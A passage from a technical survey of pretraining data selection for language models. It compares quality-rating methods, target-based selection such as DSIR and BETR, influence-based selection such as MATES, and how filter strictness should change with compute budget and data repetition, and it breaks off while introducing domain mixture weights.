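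The accuracies that Peng and colleagues report for QuRating and uniform sampling are identical to those in the original paper, so they apparently copied the figures rather than training new models. Their best model, trained on text with the top overall grade, scored 49.1. Models trained on text selected by each of their 13 individual criteria, from creativity to sensitivity, also beat QuRating's best score of 46.7. Since such different criteria all did well, the cause may be something they share, such as DataMan's larger pool or its balancing of 15 subject areas. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether grading documents individually works better than comparing them in pairs.

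### Combining several ratings

Wettig and colleagues tried to combine the benefits of all four criteria by merging the four selections and sampling from the result. This scored 45.7, below educational value alone. In later work, Xu and colleagues took a simple average of the four ratings, which scored 47.1, slightly below random selection. Zhuang and colleagues averaged 25 quality scores, which reached 44.7, below several of those scores used alone.

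One reason is that the same rating can mean different things on different scales. Xu and colleagues therefore divide each criterion's ranking into bands and have GPT-4o compare texts from each band with a random sample. The share of comparisons that a band wins becomes its new rating. If the top bands for educational value and writing style win 80% and 60% of the time, their texts get new ratings of 0.8 and 0.6 respectively. The method then adds the new ratings, giving more weight to criteria whose top bands win often and less to those that overlap with others.

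With all four QuRating criteria, this method scored 50.0, against 48.1 for the best single criterion. Because the underlying ratings are the same, the gain is good evidence that the four criteria together contain more useful information than any one alone. A version that recalculates the overlap as it narrows the selection scored 50.4. Leaving out the conversion to win rates lowered the score by 3.3 points. Putting all the criteria into a single prompt scored 47.8.

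Zhuang and colleagues learn the weights by experiment:

1. Choose random weights for the 25 scores, and select the text with the highest weighted total.
2. Train an 18-million-parameter proxy model on it and measure its loss on held-out text.
3. Repeat this 256 times, and fit a regression that predicts loss from the weights.
4. Use the regression to search for the weights with the lowest predicted loss.

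The final selection scored 47.0, 0.85 points above selection by QuRating's educational value. Educational value got the largest weight, 5.64%, while writing style got 0.05%. The team takes this as support for QuRating's finding that writing style doesn't help, but in the team's own test, selecting by writing style alone gained two points. The low weight may only mean that other scores already capture the same information.

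The weighted selection also beat random selection by 1.7 points with 3.3-billion-parameter models and by 3.1 points with 7.2-billion-parameter models. Neither test included QuRating alone, so the tests don't show whether the extra scores help at these sizes.

Zhuang and colleagues say that producing the scores takes 1.4 times as much compute as training a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which looks too low. By the standard estimate, running QuRating's rater over all 627 billion tokens of SlimPajama takes 2 × 1.3 billion × 627 billion, or 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which is already seven times the compute used in that training run.

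Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *QuaDMix*, go further and learn separate weights for each of 26 domains. They combine three existing scorers: the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers and AskLLM, which uses a language model's probability of answering "yes" to a question about quality. To find the settings, they trained 3,000 models of a million parameters each. They then trained 530-million-parameter models on 500 billion tokens:

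| Selection method | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|
| Random | 32.3 |
| AskLLM | 35.5 |
| Merged selections, as in QuRating | 36.0 |
| DCLM | 36.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 37.4 |
| QuaDMix | 39.0 |
| QuaDMix, tuned on the benchmarks' training questions | 39.5 |

Merging the three selections again did worse than using the best single scorer, but this comparison doesn't test QuRating's own ratings. Two of the scorers, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, together reached 38.7, which was most of QuaDMix's gain. The selected set had 30 billion tokens, so training passed over it about 17 times. Loosening the selection to 180 billion tokens greatly reduced the repetition but lowered the score to 35.1.

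### Many grades per document

Later annotation schemes have kept QuRating's idea of separate criteria, but several grade documents directly instead of comparing them. The CuraWeb team had a language model grade nine qualities from 0 to 3, including coherence, practical helpfulness and safety. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small models to label 18 properties, such as a text's intended audience and the region it concerns. They argue that a single score mixes up different kinds of quality and prevents users from choosing their own filters. They have released annotations for over three billion documents.

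Finer scales can also help. The *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025), which describes a small language model, found that scores from 0 to 9 selected data much more accurately than yes-or-no labels. The model's developers combined these scores with similarity to trusted examples to choose 12.5 trillion training tokens.

Criteria written for prose fit code poorly. QuRating's writing-style rating is higher for code with comments and documentation, whether or not the program works. One of the GitHub files it rated highly for educational value was a Spanish-language guide to handling text in Ruby. *Introspective X Training* (2026) describes a similar problem with five general criteria graded from 1 to 5. For code, training on higher-graded text didn't consistently improve results, and the researchers suspect that their criteria gave tidy boilerplate higher grades than correct or efficient programs.

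## Selecting documents for a target task or by their effect on a model

QuRating and the FineWeb-Edu classifier give a page the same score regardless of what the model will be used for. Other methods start from a target, such as medical abstracts or exam questions, and choose the text that most resembles the target or the text that most lowers a model's loss on the target when the model trains on it.

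### Importance resampling with DSIR

Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, select text whose words and word pairs occur about as often as they do in the target. Their method, DSIR, has four steps:

1. List each document's words and pairs of neighbouring words, hash each item into one of 10,000 buckets, and count the items per bucket.
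2. Work out how often each bucket occurs in the target text and in the raw pool. These frequencies serve as two simple language models that ignore word order beyond pairs.
3. Under each model, a document's probability is the product of its items' bucket frequencies. Divide one by the other to get the importance weight, w(x) = p_target(x) / p_pool(x).
4. Draw documents without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

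Suppose the target is a set of home-repair guides and the pool holds two four-word documents. With invented frequencies, and single words only:

| Word | Frequency in target | Frequency in pool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2 |
| off | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3 |
| the | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| water | 0.8% | 0.2% | 4 |
| call | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5 |
| our | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5 |
| Dayton | 0.001% | 0.001% | 1 |
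| plumbers | 0.02% | 0.01% | 2 |

"Turn off the water" has a weight of 2 × 3 × 1 × 4 = 24, and "Call our Dayton plumbers" has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 0.5. The first is therefore 48 times as likely to be picked in a draw.

DSIR needs no neural network. It selected 100 million documents from the Pile in 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine.

Xie and colleagues trained small BERT models on text selected from the Pile, with Wikipedia and books as the target. The average GLUE score was 82.3 with DSIR, 80.3 with random selection and 79.9 with GPT-3's classifier rule. They also gave RoBERTa further training on text selected for each of eight classification tasks. The average F1 score was 83.8 with DSIR, 82.6 with random text and 83.5 with collections that experts had chosen. Using the worst of the eight targets for each task lowered F1 by 6% on average, so the harm from a badly chosen target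 can exceed the 1.2-point gain that DSIR made over random text.

### Proportional draws and cut-offs

Drawing in proportion to the weights makes the selection resemble the target, because the weights cancel out the pool's own proportions:

p_pool(x) × p_target(x) / p_pool(x) = p_target(x)

In the earlier example of news stories and physics answers, a classifier with a cut-off removed all the news. Proportional sampling would instead keep the reference text's ratio of four news stories to every physics answer, as long as the pool has enough of both.

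On GLUE, DSIR scored 82.3 when it sampled documents in proportion to their importance weights and 81.4 when it took only those above a cut-off. Nearly all of the difference came from three of the eight tasks, and the cut-off did slightly better on four, so this is weak evidence for proportional sampling.

In practice the two can be almost the same, because DSIR multiplies ratios over the whole document. If both example documents were twice as long with the same mix of words, their weights would be 576 and 0.25, a ratio of 2,304 instead of 48. Among pages of several hundred words, the weights differ so much that chance has little effect on the selection. DSIR also tends to favour short pages, because most web pages resemble the web more than the target, so extra words usually lower their weight.

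Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting the text into pieces of equal length. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) applied DSIR to whole web pages and attributed much of its weak performance to length bias. DSIR also failed to beat random selection in the QuRating experiments.

### Ranking pages by similarity to benchmark questions

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR, which uses benchmark questions as the target:

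1. Compute embeddings for the benchmarks' training questions, with their answers, and for 10 million sample pages.
2. For each question, rank the pages by similarity. A page's score is the best rank it gets from any question.
3. Train a fastText classifier to recognise the top 10% of these pages, and use it to filter the whole pool.

Scoring pages by their average rank instead of their best rank lowered accuracy on ten benchmarks from 62.2% to 58.2%. A fastText classifier trained directly to separate benchmark questions from web pages was right 99.5% of the time, but scoring pages with it gave a benchmark accuracy of 59.7%. The questions look so unlike web pages that the classifier may have learned little beyond their format.

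The BETR team trained over 500 models on different selections and fitted scaling laws for compute budgets from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs. Selecting text for the ten benchmarks cut the compute needed to match the accuracy reached with DCLM's own classifier by a factor of 1.8 on DCLM's pool and 2.5 on the Nemotron-CC pool. Compared with no filtering, it cut compute by a factor of 4.7 on both pools. The saving varied greatly by task. On Nemotron-CC it was a factor of 10.4 for the science questions in ARC-Easy but only 1.8 for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

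The best filter became less strict as models grew. Of the four settings tested, keeping the top 3% was best at 10²⁰ FLOPs and the top 10% at around 10²². Extrapolating the fitted curves suggests that the top 30% would be best beyond 10²³ FLOPs. The best share to keep rose roughly with the fourth root of compute, or about 1.8 times for each tenfold increase. It rose much more slowly when the team kept model size fixed and only trained for longer. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so repetition doesn't explain the trend.

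*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), which proposes a rival method, questions BETR's ranking. Filtering a fixed pool more strictly lowered accuracy by 0.5 points with BETR but raised it by 1.8 points with the paper's own method. Random selection also lost 0.7 points in the same test, so BETR's loss may come from having less text to train on.

### The influence of one document

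A document's resemblance to the target data is only an indirect sign that it will help. Influence methods directly estimate how much training on the document would change a model's loss on a target set.

Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss on document x, and g_T the gradient of the loss on the target set. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η × g(x). To first order, the target loss then changes by

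ΔL_T ≈ −η × g_T · g(x)

If a model with two parameters has target-loss gradient g_T = (2, 1) and learning rate η = 0.01, a training step on a document with gradient (3, 1) changes the target loss by −0.01 × (6 + 1) = −0.07, so the document helps. A document with gradient (−1, 1) changes the loss by −0.01 × (−2 + 1) = +0.01, so it does slight harm.

Computing g(x) takes about as much compute as training on x, so scoring a whole pool this way takes about as much compute as training on all of it. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024) report in *MATES* that for a 410-million-parameter model, selecting data with LESS, which compares gradients, took 38 times as much compute as the training run.

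The formula also covers only one training step. The classical influence function estimates how the fully trained model would change if a document counted slightly more. It requires the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters, or 10¹⁸ entries for a billion-parameter model.

### Predicting influence with a small model

MATES measures influence on a small sample and trains another model to predict the rest:

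1. Train the main model on random text for 10,000 steps.
2. For each document in a held-out sample, take one training step on it from the current model and record how far the loss falls on LAMBADA, a task that involves predicting the last word of a passage.
3. Train a small BERT model to predict these changes from the documents' text.
4. Score the pool with the BERT model, and sample 20% of it with a temperature, as in QuRating.
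5. Train the main model on this selection for another 10,000 steps, then return to step 2.

For a billion-parameter model, each measurement took about 2.5 seconds on one GPU. The 160,000 measurements for a full run would take 14 hours on eight GPUs, compared with four days for the training.

Yu and colleagues trained models on 25 billion tokens of C4. They averaged accuracy over nine tasks, which did not include LAMBADA, and their compute totals include the compute used for selecting documents.

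| Selection method | Accuracy, 410 million parameters | Compute (10¹⁹ FLOPs) | Accuracy, 1 billion parameters | Compute (10¹⁹ FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 6.35 | 46.4 | 17.67 |
| DSIR, Wikipedia as target | 44.3 | 6.35 | 46.3 | 17.67 |
| SemDeDup | 45.2 | 7.81 | 47.1 | 19.13 |
| QuRating, educational value | 45.2 | 26.35 | 46.9 | 37.67 |
| MATES | 45.8 | 8.11 | 47.5 | 19.97 |

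The larger MATES model matched random selection's final accuracy with 43% of the total compute. Yu and colleagues say MATES nearly doubles the gain from QuRating, but SemDeDup is the stronger baseline at a billion parameters, and MATES beat it by only 0.4 points. The paper's standard errors for each task imply that the limited number of questions alone creates an uncertainty of roughly 0.4 points in each average.

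Repeating the measurements during training seems to matter. A predictor trained on one early or late checkpoint never reached a correlation of 0.5 with influences measured at other points, while the regularly updated one reached about 0.7. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that a model needs different text as it learns. One Wikipedia page about American football ranked near the top of 80,000 documents after 20,000 steps and around 23,000th after 30,000 steps. Part of such a change could be noise, since each measurement is based on a single step.

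### Documents that help less together

MATES adds up influences as if documents didn't affect each other, although a second copy of a page adds little after the first.

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, therefore measure the influence of documents in pairs. Their predictor multiplies the second document's influence by a factor that starts at 1 − s, where s is the similarity of the two embeddings, so a document identical to the first would initially add nothing and an unrelated one would count in full. Training then adjusts the factor.

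The tests used text that DCLM had already filtered. With 412-million-parameter models, the CORE score was 21.4 for random selection, 22.3 for MATES and 23.5 for the new method. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, the scores were 29.5, 30.3 and 30.7. The "10%" improvement in the abstract is the relative gain over random selection at the smaller size. At the larger size, that gain is 4%, and the lead over MATES is only 0.4 points. Selection took 12.2% of total compute for the smaller model and 6.7% for the larger.

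*BLISS* (2025) raises a related objection, that looking at a single training step misses effects that build up over a full run. It trains a small proxy model on weighted documents and learns the weights that help most. However, in *AutoMixer* (2025), a 75-million-parameter model identified mostly the same low-influence documents as a 350-million-parameter one, but found fewer of the highly influential ones. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) warns that relying too heavily on influence may also reduce data diversity.

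*MobileLLM-R2* uses a much simpler estimate in its main selection step. It sorts sample documents from mathematics, code and web text into 64 clusters, scores each candidate by how much its word sequences overlap with a target cluster's, and accepts it with a probability that depends on the score. The paper calls this an influence estimator, but it measures resemblance, as DSIR does, and involves no training steps. A full round takes about 2,000 CPU-hours, which the paper describes as negligible compared with training one proxy model. The accepted documents determine the share of each data source.

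### Training towards the benchmark

An obvious objection to all this is that a model trained on text chosen for a benchmark will do well on the benchmark without being better in general. BETR's own results support it. These 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from DCLM's pool:

| Selection method | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
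| BETR, targeting the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, targeting the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Selecting text for the ten standard benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points and lowered scores on the other benchmarks by 2.1. Selecting for narrower targets affected scores on other benchmarks more. In shorter runs, a model trained on text selected for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, scored 28.7 on MMLU, close to the score from guessing, while one trained on text selected for MMLU scored 53.0.

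The BETR team replies that every selection method has a target, whether or not its designers state it. DCLM's developers, for instance, chose their reference text by testing candidates on benchmarks. The BETR team also argues that a wide range of targets produces a generally capable model. The last row is consistent with that, but its scores hardly differ from those of DCLM's classifier on either set, including the 39 benchmarks that BETR targeted. On the Nemotron-CC pool, the same broad targeting beat DCLM's classifier by 0.7 points on the ten benchmarks it had not targeted. BETR's large compute savings therefore apply mostly to tasks that developers already know they want the model to do well.

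Kim and colleagues tested the objection with three training runs per setting. They selected text for seven tasks and also measured accuracy on four others. Besides DSIR, they tried a filter that removes the pages whose word frequencies pull the corpus furthest from the target's. These are the results for models trained on 70 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu:

| Selection method | Target tasks, 1.34 billion parameters | Other tasks, 1.34 billion | Target tasks, 3.33 billion | Other tasks, 3.33 billion |
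|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.12 | 42.60 | 62.80 | 44.85 |
| DSIR | 60.15 | 41.14 | 62.77 | 43.39 |
| Word-frequency filter | 61.85 | 43.40 | 64.64 | 45.61 |

DSIR lowered accuracy on tasks outside the target at both sizes, and Kim and colleagues found the same with BETR. The word-frequency filter did not lower accuracy on those tasks, although most of its gain was on the target tasks. Selecting for a target therefore often, but not always, reduces accuracy elsewhere. Kim and colleagues describe their gains as an upper bound because they built the target from the same tasks they used for testing.

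### Checking for leaked questions

Selection is more likely to favour leaked benchmark questions when the benchmark itself is the target. Developers therefore usually take the target from the benchmark's separate training questions, in addition to searching the corpus for test questions.

BETR's accuracy was almost the same whether its target came from training questions (62.3%) or test questions (62.4%). Removing matching passages from DCLM's pool lowered accuracy only from 62.5% to 62.3%. The team did not clean Nemotron-CC this way because it includes text rephrased by language models, which word matching can't detect. BETR's largest savings over DCLM's classifier came from that pool.

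Kim and colleagues checked whether their filter's gain came from test questions copied into the training data. Dropping test questions that shared 13 consecutive words with the training text changed the gain by at most 0.05 points. They also removed the matching documents from DCLM's data, selected again and trained a new model, which kept 3.40 points of the original 4.13-point gain. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on verbatim copies, but neither test rules out an effect from paraphrased questions.

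## How strict a filter should be for a given compute budget

A strict filter leaves less text to train on, so a long run has to repeat that text more often. The best cut-off therefore depends on the token budget.

Take an invented pool of 100 trillion tokens, a strict filter that keeps 2% of it and a loose one that keeps 20%:

| Token budget | Epochs, strict filter | Epochs, loose filter |
|---|---|---|
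| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 10 trillion | 5 | 0.5 |
| 100 trillion | 50 | 5 |

With a training budget of 1 trillion tokens, neither filter requires repetition, so the strict one is preferable if its text is better. With 10 trillion, the strict filter requires five passes over its text, which usually does little harm. With 100 trillion, under Muennighoff and colleagues' decay law, 50 passes over the strict text are worth about 32 trillion new tokens, and five passes over the loose text are worth about 90 trillion. The strict text would have to be nearly three times as useful per token to make up the difference.

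### Where the best cut-off moves as training gets longer

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, measured this reversal on captioned images. They trained some CLIP models on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from the web, and others on only the 10% whose image and caption matched best. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, a model trained on the filtered pairs had seen each one about 35 times.

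To predict the best cut-off, they start from a power law for a model's error after n examples:

error = a × n^b + d

A more negative b means that the error falls faster. They assume that b shrinks with repetition, so that after k earlier passes it is

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the half-life in passes. The best tenth of the pool had b = −0.18, and the fourth-best tenth had b = −0.10. The best tenth therefore falls to the level of new data from the fourth once (1/2)^(k/τ) = 0.10/0.18, which happens at k = 0.85τ. In the fitted curves, this took about four passes. For accuracy on ImageNet, the law recommends keeping the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% for up to 350 million and the top 30% after that.

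The crossing points themselves don't apply to text. CLIP learns by comparing the pairs in a batch with each other, so doubling the pool quadruples the possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues note that the reversal could therefore come much later with a larger pool.

Text shows the same direction of change. In Sedova and colleagues' mixtures, the top 5% of documents gave the lowest loss until about 5 billion training tokens, when the top 10% overtook it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, fitted a formula for loss to 27 runs with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, then used it to search for the best mix of quality levels. These are some of its recommendations for a source of 500 billion tokens, with the number of passes worked out from the shares:

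| Model | Training tokens | From the top 5% | From the next 15% | From the next 20% | Passes over the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters | 300 billion | 76% | 23% | 1% | 9 |
| 1.2 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 50% | 49% | 1% | 20 |
| 7 billion parameters | 300 billion | 55% | 44% | 0% | 7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 40% | 39% | 21% | 16 |

Larger models and longer runs both call for more lower-ranked text. The best text is still repeated more times as the budget grows, because its share of the mix falls more slowly than the budget rises. Most of these mixes are untested forecasts, but the team did train a 2.5-billion-parameter model on its recommended mix, which gave a lower loss than the fixed mixes it was compared with. On 25 new mixes for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.76, which is high enough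 to discard bad mixes but not to choose between ones with similar losses.

A larger compute budget can favor a looser filter even when no data is repeated. The analysis of the BETR experiments assumed unlimited data, and the best share of data to keep still rose with compute.

### When repeating strictly filtered text pays

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari et al., 2025) compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over the larger dataset it was drawn from. The larger dataset had been filtered with RefinedWeb's rules but not with DCLM's classifier, which keeps the top 10%. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave higher CORE scores at every compute budget tested, up to about 1.9 × 10²² FLOPs (a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens).

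The result depended on raising the weight decay. These are the largest model's CORE scores when it trained on DCLM-Baseline:

| Epochs | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With the usual weight decay, training for ten epochs on the same text gave results 6.1 points worse than training on new text of the same quality. Doubling the weight decay reduced the gap to 2.7 points. Fang and colleagues suggest multiplying weight decay by roughly the square root of the number of epochs, but in this table doubling it worked best for two, five and ten epochs.

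Repeating the strict set stopped being worthwhile when it had too few unique tokens for the size of the model. Models trained on more tokens per parameter could repeat it more times before one pass over the looser set worked as well. The comparison ends after one pass over the looser set. A run three times as long would make 30 passes over the strict set and three over the looser one, and Fang and colleagues expect the looser set to work better with that much compute.

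### Setting repeats document by document

A dataset builder can repeat some documents more often than others. Suppose there is room for ten documents, counting repeats. The builder could include the ten best documents once each, or the best two four times each and the third twice. Under a graded rule, the top four documents would appear four, three, two and one times, respectively.

Fang and colleagues tested such rules on DCLM-Baseline, which still contains many duplicates because its builders deduplicated it in separate parts. They ranked each page by the worse of its two positions, one for classifier score and one for number of copies, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens:

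| Selection from 3.8 trillion tokens | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Global deduplication, then a random sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Only pages with at least seven copies, one copy of each | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Best-ranked pages, once each | 46.1 | 46.0 |
| Best-ranked pages, four times each | 44.6 | 38.5 |
| Up to four copies, depending on rank | 46.0 | 44.2 |

Pages with many copies were better than average, which supports Penedo and colleagues' explanation of why global deduplication was harmful. Repeating pages had no advantage here, because 3.8 trillion tokens contain plenty of good pages for a training run of 138 billion tokens.

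To imitate scarcity, the team cut DCLM-Baseline to 280 billion tokens while preserving its groups of duplicates. A model trained on a sample with the same pattern of duplicates scored 34.1 on CORE. Controlling the number of copies raised the score to 40.4 with either of two simple rules, and to 41.2 with a graded rule that allowed up to five copies. Most of the gain came from setting the number of copies by rule instead of keeping each page as often as it appeared in the crawl. The extra 0.8 points from the graded rule could be noise.

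### Training on unfiltered text

Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset is best when text is limited but compute is not. They judged each dataset by the lowest loss that training on it could reach, across all model sizes and training lengths.

Their main experiment used the sample of 670 million Common Crawl tokens and five filters. The loosest filter required each page to contain at least two common English words, such as "the" or "with", and kept 50.4% of the tokens. The strictest, the full DCLM pipeline, kept only about 14 million tokens. A training run long enough for one pass over the unfiltered sample makes about 48 passes over those 14 million tokens.

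The unfiltered sample was the worst of the six datasets with little compute and the best with the most compute. It overtook the others earlier as models grew. The held-out text came from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a synthetic corpus, all much cleaner than the raw crawl, so the test should, if anything, have favoured filtering.

Because 14 million tokens is very little for a billion-parameter model, Mohri and colleagues also ran a comparison in which the DCLM-filtered set had 100 million tokens, about seven times its proportional share. The unfiltered sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

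The experiment shows that five existing filters discard text that a large model can use. It doesn't show that spam is useful, because several of the filters also removed other text, such as pages in languages other than English. A better filter might still outperform no filter, and the team didn't try a very loose one, such as one that removes only the worst tenth of pages.

### Adding random strings and shuffled pages

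Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token sample to see how much bad text a model can tolerate. The first was random sequences drawn from 10,000 made-up words, like "wesqae" and "xkk", and the second was additional web pages with their words shuffled.

Both kinds harmed the smallest model, and the harm shrank as models grew. The random strings came close to being harmless, and a small amount (20% of the sample's size) slightly lowered the loss. The team suggests this may have reduced overfitting.

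Shuffled pages were more useful. After about 11 billion training tokens, a 330-million-parameter model did better with them than without, except when they outnumbered the original text eight to one. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together. For example, scrambling "The capital of France is Paris" leaves "France" and "Paris" close to each other. The shuffled pages also gave the model new text to learn from when it would otherwise have repeated its data.

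The one lasting harm from the shuffled pages was that the model got worse at predicting the first word of a page, because it can't distinguish a normal page from a shuffled one until it has a few words of context.

### Why a large model can absorb poor text

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of this. Suppose the data comes from k tasks, such as ordinary prose and shuffled pages, and the inputs of different tasks never overlap. The model predicts an output by multiplying the input by a matrix of rank r, where the rank is the number of independent patterns the matrix can represent. The lowest error it can reach, beyond unavoidable noise, is

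σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ₖ

where each σ² measures how much one pattern contributes to the outputs, in order of size. The best model of rank r learns the r largest patterns and misses the rest.

Suppose 10% of the data is good text and 90% is junk, each with one pattern of equal strength. The values of σ² are then 0.9 for the junk and 0.1 for the good text. A model of rank 1 trained on all the data learns only the junk pattern. If the junk is filtered out, the model learns the good pattern fully. A model of rank 2 learns both patterns without filtering, so filtering does not improve it.

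This explains why junk might stop harming models as they grow, but not why it would help them. The proof also assumes unlimited data, so it ignores repetition, which causes much of the difference between real filters. It further assumes that the model can distinguish the two kinds of text using only the input.

### False text that looks good

A page that says the capital of France is Copenhagen may look just like a correct one. A model can't tell the two apart by appearance, whatever its capacity, so Mohri and colleagues expect such pages to do harm.

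They work out when a filter would help. Let p be the share of relevant pages that give the right answer, and suppose the filter keeps a share t of these and a share f of the wrong ones. After filtering, the share of right answers is

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Filtering raises the share of text that is accurate, p, only if the fraction of inaccurate text it keeps, f, is smaller than the fraction of accurate text it keeps, t. With t = 0.5 and f = 0.25, filtering raises p from 60% to 75%, but from 95% only to 97%. A filter that ignores accuracy and removes 99% of the text may also remove nearly every page on an obscure fact.

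To estimate p, the team searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini classify them. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1 in all four subjects. This is reassuring about exam facts with rare keywords, but it is weak evidence about medical advice, politics or other topics on which people publish false claims on purpose.

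### The forecast for the whole of Common Crawl

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison on samples of up to 10 billion tokens and with models of up to 7 billion parameters. To save compute, they kept only one filter, the RefinedWeb rules. With a billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook filtered text after about one pass over the smallest sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. Making the sample 15 times as large therefore increased the training tokens needed about 150 times. Larger models needed fewer passes, while with an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text never overtook filtered text on the largest sample.

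They then extrapolated to the 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's raw pool, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four epochs. Under both assumptions, the crossing is near 10³⁰ FLOPs. The paper estimates the largest known training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, a factor of 2,000 below the crossing, and cites a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

The two fits describe very different runs, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. By the standard formula, a run of 10³⁰ FLOPs at 600 tokens per parameter would train a model of about 17 trillion parameters for about 42 epochs over the pool. With four epochs, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters. Each fit has at most five points, one per model size, and the team had to extrapolate some of the crossings used for them. The billion-parameter model's crossing on 10 billion tokens took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the forecast extrapolates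 to more than a billion times as much compute. It could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

Duplicates are another reason for doubt, because they are rare in small random samples. When Fang and colleagues built DCLM-Baseline from 20 times as many crawl files, near-duplicates rose from 33% to 83% of its documents. Their sample that reproduced the full set's pattern of duplicates scored ten points lower than an ordinary random sample. Deduplication may still be necessary at 10³⁰ FLOPs, even if quality filtering is not.

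Mohri and colleagues also relied mainly on loss, and found similar but much noisier trends on three benchmarks. They didn't test how the models behave after tuning for chat, and they used only dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token.

Jha and colleagues found that mixtures of experts, the design of many large models, are more sensitive to repeated data than dense models. With 80 million active parameters, dense models tolerated about eight passes over the data, while mixtures of experts began to degrade at four and fell behind the dense models at 32. The damage depended on total rather than active parameters. This sensitivity favours looser filters for mixtures of experts, though nobody has tested these models on unfiltered text at the scale of Mohri and colleagues' larger runs.

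### Choosing a filter on an ordinary budget

Fang and colleagues' results favour strict filtering and Mohri and colleagues' don't, but text was far scarcer in Mohri and colleagues' experiments. Fang and colleagues' largest model had two unique tokens of strictly filtered text per parameter, while a billion-parameter model in Mohri and colleagues' main experiment had 0.014, or 0.1 with the enlarged set. Almost every real training run is closer to Fang and colleagues' case. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs, about 12 million times less than the forecast crossing, and DCLM-Baseline could supply all the text without a second pass. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important when compute is limited.

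Strict filtering can improve models even in languages with less text. *Repetition over Diversity* reports average scores on six German benchmarks for 350-million-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Models scored 34.4 after one pass over random web text, 36.5 after one pass over lightly filtered text, and 39.2 after 3.6 passes over the most strictly filtered text. However, a model trained for 4.8 passes on another team's strictly filtered German dataset scored only 33.1, so repetition helps only if the filter selects good text.

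Jha and colleagues come closest to a published reply to Mohri and colleagues, and they cite both sides. In their experiments, models trained on raw text seen once did better than models trained on filtered text seen 32 times, but worse when both kinds of text were repeated equally. This suggests that a strict filter does harm mainly by forcing repetition, rather than by removing poor text that has hidden value. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, greatly reduced the harm from many passes, while weight decay between 0.05 and 0.4 made little difference. Fang and colleagues did find weight decay useful, so both are worth testing when a builder plans to repeat data.

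A sensible first step is to divide the token budget by the size of each candidate set, which gives the number of passes over that set. If the most strictly filtered set needs no more than about five passes, it is probably the best choice. At around ten passes, it may still be the best choice with stronger regularisation. Well beyond ten, the evidence favours a looser cut-off, or a mix that repeats the best pages and uses the next best for the rest of the budget.

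Pilot runs need to make as many passes over their data as the final run, which means shrinking the pool along with the budget. If a pilot draws 10 billion tokens from a set of 2 trillion, it repeats almost nothing, so the strict filter will look better even if the final run would pass over that set 50 times.

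## Setting the proportions of domains

After deduplication and filtering, builders still have to choose the domain weights, the shares of training tokens that come from each domain. These add up to 1:

h₁ + h₂ + … + h_k = 1

Suppose a pool holds 900 billion tokens of web text, 90 billion of code and 10 billion of Wikipedia, and the token budget is 500 billion. Three possible mixtures give these weights and epochs:

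| Mixture | Web text | Code | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 90% (0.5 epochs) | 9% (0.5) | 1% (0.5) |
| Equal shares | 33% (0.2) | 33% (1.9) | 33% (17) |
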